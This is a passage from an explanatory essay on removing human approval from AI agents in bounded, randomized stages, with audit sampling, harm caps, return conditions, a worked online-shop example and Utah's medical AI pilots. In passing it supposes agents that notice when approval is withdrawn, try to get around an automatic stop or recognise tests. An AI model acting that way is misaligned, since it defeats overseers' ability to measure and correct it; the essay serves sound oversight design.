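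Actual-use trials of over-the-counter drugs remove the doctor for everyone, so they have no comparison group that keeps one. Such a group matters because results often get worse after a good period anyway. Lehert (2026), in *Methodological considerations for analyzing enriched enrolment randomized withdrawal trials*, put 36 trials on a common scale where lower scores are better. The average score fell from 7.9 to 3.1 while everyone took the drug. It then rose to 6.1 in the placebo groups and to 4.1 among patients who stayed on the drug. One likely reason for the rise among those who stayed on it is regression to the mean, since researchers select patients when they are doing well, which tends not to last. A company that chooses the ten task types with the cleanest records for unsupervised operation should likewise expect some increase in harm on those tasks, even if the approvers stay.

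The known weaknesses of these trials suggest some rules for agents:

- Researchers often miss side effects, because patients who tolerated the drug badly tend to leave before the random assignment. On average, only 62% of the patients in Lehert's trials got that far. If a developer leaves out the tasks on which approvers often intervened, the result doesn't cover those tasks and the promotion shouldn't either.
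- The open phase can carry over into the second one. An agent whose approver corrected its first ten steps starts the eleventh with a clean history. The developer should therefore assign whole sessions and withhold approval from the first action.
- Patients may notice the switch. An agent may notice too, so the software should answer its approval requests automatically, with the same wording and delay as a person.

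The developer should also not rely on the agent to make the random selection. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) gave agents a policy of sending about 1% or 0.5% of requests to human review at random, regardless of content. The agents did this poorly when their inputs were shared or structured, which wouldn't affect an ordinary random number generator.

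### Caps, stops and later review

The stage needs a cap on the number of actions, the value of each one, or both, because random assignment doesn't limit the damage the agent can do. It also needs an automatic stop, such as a rule that suspends the agent after three failed payments in a row. Clinical trial designers have a related idea called early escape. According to *Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials*, these designs minimise the time patients spend on a treatment they aren't responding to.

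In a large stage, people can't review every action afterwards, but they can estimate the number of harms from a sample. Suppose the AI takes 20,000 actions without prior approval and an automatic checker flags 500 of them. Reviewers read all 500 and a random tenth of the rest, and find 40 harms among the flagged actions and five among the unflagged ones. Each of those five counts as ten because reviewers read only a tenth of the unflagged actions, so the estimate is 40 + 50 = 90 harms. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that estimates from random audits can be right on average even when the model that predicts the outcomes of unread cases is wrong. For this to hold, the developer has to set each action's chance of review beforehand and draw the cases independently.

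*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) looks for the fewest reviews that keep uncorrected errors below a chosen level. Its guarantee holds no matter when errors occur, but it assumes that auditors correct every error they review. This assumption can fail badly, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the planted commands. Reviewers therefore need testing with seeded faults, just as live supervisors do.

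### The nearest examples in Utah

Utah's medical pilots come close to this design, but they withdraw physician approval in stages rather than at random. The newest, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI system write initial prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes by itself for 500 patients, while a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

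The 500-patient stage is a good example of limiting the harm from errors. The system doesn't treat severe acne and can choose only from pre-approved creams and other topical treatments. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. If that holds, up to 20 of the 500 patients might get a treatment that a clinician wouldn't have chosen, and a physician could correct most of these within about a day. But the pilot has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of removing approval from other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

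Agreement with physicians is also an awkward pass mark because physicians disagree with each other. Slides on the Doctronic pilot, in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Early figures put their agreement with the AI at 91%. If two physicians also agree on about 91% of renewals, a human physician would fail the 98% gate that Utah set for Legion's psychiatric drugs, though physicians may agree more often about those drugs. A reviewer could then meet the gate by objecting less. Grading each disagreement by the harm it could do, as Doctronic has done, is more useful. In the first reports, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, no grade was above "minor-to-moderate risk".

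Reviewing cases afterwards can also miss things that live review might catch. In a letter to Utah's medical board, the American College of Physicians points out that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Because the file contains only what the AI asked about, some reviews in a bounded stage should include contacting the patient or customer.

### An agent worked through

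Suppose an online shop has an agent that changes delivery addresses, cancels orders and grants refunds of up to $50. Over several months it handles 20,000 actions under live approval. The approvers intervene 600 times and miss 18 harmful actions, or 0.09% of the total.

Engineers pick 100 of the 600 interventions at random and replay them in a copy of the shop's systems, this time letting the agent continue. Twelve of the 100 would have caused harm. If the same share holds for all 600, the approvers prevented 72 harms, and the agent alone would have caused:

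> (18 + 600 × 12/100) ÷ 20,000 = 90 ÷ 20,000 = 0.45%

That is five times the observed rate. The shop now lets 100 randomly chosen sessions, with about 2,000 actions, run without approval. It should expect about nine harms, compared with about two if the approvers had stayed, so the test would cause about seven extra harms. The shop would lose at most $450 if all nine were wrong refunds, and at most $100,000 if all 2,000 actions were.

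From sampling error alone, the count in the 2,000 actions would fall between 5 and 15 about 90% of the time. The estimate of nine is also uncertain, because the engineers replayed only 100 interventions. Including that uncertainty gives a 95% range of about 3 to 17.

Now suppose that 20 harms occur. If the estimate were sound, a count that high would occur in only about one stage in 160. The most likely explanation is that supervision had kept the agent out of situations that the replay also missed. Checking when the harms occurred within their sessions can help confirm this. If most of them come late, after a small error that an approver would have corrected, the agent has been reaching situations it never faced under supervision. If they look just like the actions that approvers used to refuse, the engineers probably judged the replays too leniently. Either way, the shop should replace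 its estimate of 0.45% with 1%, plus or minus about half a percentage point.

These ranges assume that harms are independent. If the 20 harms came from only two bad sessions, the evidence of a generally higher rate would be much weaker. A stage of this size can also miss a fairly large error in the estimated rate. If the true rate were 0.9%, twice the estimate, the count would exceed 17 only about half the time.

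### The order of decisions

The shop should make its decisions in this order, because each one depends on those before it.

1. State the claim. For example: with this version, on these three kinds of task and in sessions of up to 30 actions, at most 1% of unapproved actions cause harm. The claim is too vague if nobody can name a result that would contradict it, or if two reviewers who read the same 50 cases disagree about which ones were harmful.

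2. Fix the exposure and the pass mark. With 12 harms in 2,000 actions, the 95% upper bound is just under 1%, so 12 is the most the shop can allow. An agent with the estimated rate of 0.45% would pass 88% of the time, and one at 1% would pass 4% of the time. This step has failed if someone extends the stage after seeing the count, or if the approved and unapproved sessions turn out to contain different work.

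3. Measure the catch rate with seeded faults. The replay implies that approvers caught 72 of 90 hazardous errors, or 80%. If they catch only half of the seeded ones, they should have missed about as many real errors as they caught. That would mean 72 missed errors, but the log contains 18 harms, so as many as 54 may have happened without anyone noticing.

4. Replay the interventions, along with some actions that the approvers allowed. If the replay often gets the known outcomes of the allowed actions wrong, its verdicts on the interventions aren't reliable either.

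5. Set the return conditions, which say when approval comes back. They have failed if a manager waives one after the agent has met it, or if nobody is available to resume approving.

6. Run the bounded stage. The table shows how to read the count.

| Harms in 2,000 unapproved actions | What it suggests | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Fewer than the estimate allows, so the reviewers may be missing harms | Tests the reviewers before promoting the agent |
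| 3–12 | The estimate holds and the claim passes | Promotes the agent for these tasks |
| 13–17 | The estimate may be right, but the agent hasn't met the claim | Restores approval and improves the agent or plans a larger stage |
| 18 or more | The estimate is probably too low | Restores approval at once and looks for what the replay missed |

In the third row, the shop would not have shown that the agent is good enough to work alone, so the result is not a near pass, even though fifteen harms would be within the range that the supervised record predicted.

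### Return conditions

A limit of 18 harms can take effect before the stage ends. An agent on course to cause 20 harms during the stage would reach it after roughly 1,800 actions. Unlike repeated significance tests, daily checks against the limit don't make a false alarm more likely, because the total can only go up. However, slow review delays the response. If the agent takes 100 actions a day and reviewers are a week behind, it will take 700 more actions before anyone knows it has reached the limit. A growing backlog should therefore be a return condition too.

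Some events, such as an action outside the agent's permitted tasks or an attempt to get around the automatic stop, should restore the approval requirement even if they happen only once. The shop should list these events before a launch date depends on them.

A power to stop a deployment is a weaker safeguard than a preset condition for returning it to closer supervision. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason. If the company misses an obligation, the state can ask for fuller reports and a plan, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. These powers are strong, but someone has to decide to use them while patients and the company depend on the service. The state has a firmer rule for moving forward, since the Office explains that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". A numerical threshold for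 moving back would make the return to closer supervision less dependent on someone deciding to act.

Returning to supervised operation also requires approvers. If the shop reassigns them on the day it promotes the agent, its only way to pull back is to switch the agent off. The shop could instead leave a random 5% of sessions under approval, which would keep some approvers in practice and preserve the comparison group.

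### New versions and wider tasks

The shop's calculation applies to only one version of the agent. A new model may propose different actions, which would change the 600 interventions, the 18 harms and the catch rate together. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues present a method for carrying a driving record over to a new season, but they leave changes to the system itself for future work.

The shop can run the old and new versions side by side without approval, as in a canary release. But it would need about 17,000 actions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the harm rate from 0.45% to 0.675%. A company that changes its model every month may never collect that many. It could instead replay the old interventions on the new version, repeat the bounded stage with the same limits, and use the old record only as a reason to expect a similar result.

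Adding tasks is easier to handle if the developer keeps separate records for the new ones. Suppose the shop also lets the agent pay suppliers, and these payments make up 10% of its actions. If 5% of the payments go wrong, the overall harm rate doubles from 0.45% to about 0.9%, even though the agent's performance on the old tasks hasn't changed. The shop can let the old tasks continue without approval and require approval for every payment action at first. It should also check sessions that mix the two, because an error in an old task, such as a wrong account number, can now lead to a wrong payment.

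### Rare and irreversible harms

If an agent deletes a customer's only copy of a file once in a million actions, a stage of 2,000 actions has a 0.2% chance of including such a deletion. If none occurs, the upper bound on the deletion rate is still about one in 670 actions, which is too high to be reassuring. A longer stage would eventually produce the evidence, but only by losing customers' files. Utah's policy office follows this reasoning in its medical pilots, and is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would be more harmful or harder to undo.

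A bounded stage also covers only actions with little at stake. A model that behaves well when issuing $50 refunds might behave worse with access to the company's bank account, either because the task is harder or because it has more to gain. Random assignment can't address this, since neither group contains high-stakes actions.

The support for these cases has to come from outside the record. The most reliable approach is to make the harm impossible, or nearly so. Nolla's system can't invent a treatment, regardless of how it behaves in its first 500 cases. A developer can similarly deny an agent permission to delete backups, or delay every deletion by 30 days. Engineers can test such limits directly and sometimes prove that they hold. For harms that can't be blocked this way, the developer can simulate the dangerous situation and look for failures, although the model may recognise the test.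 If too much doubt remains, a person can continue to approve the few irreversible actions while the agent does the rest of its work alone.
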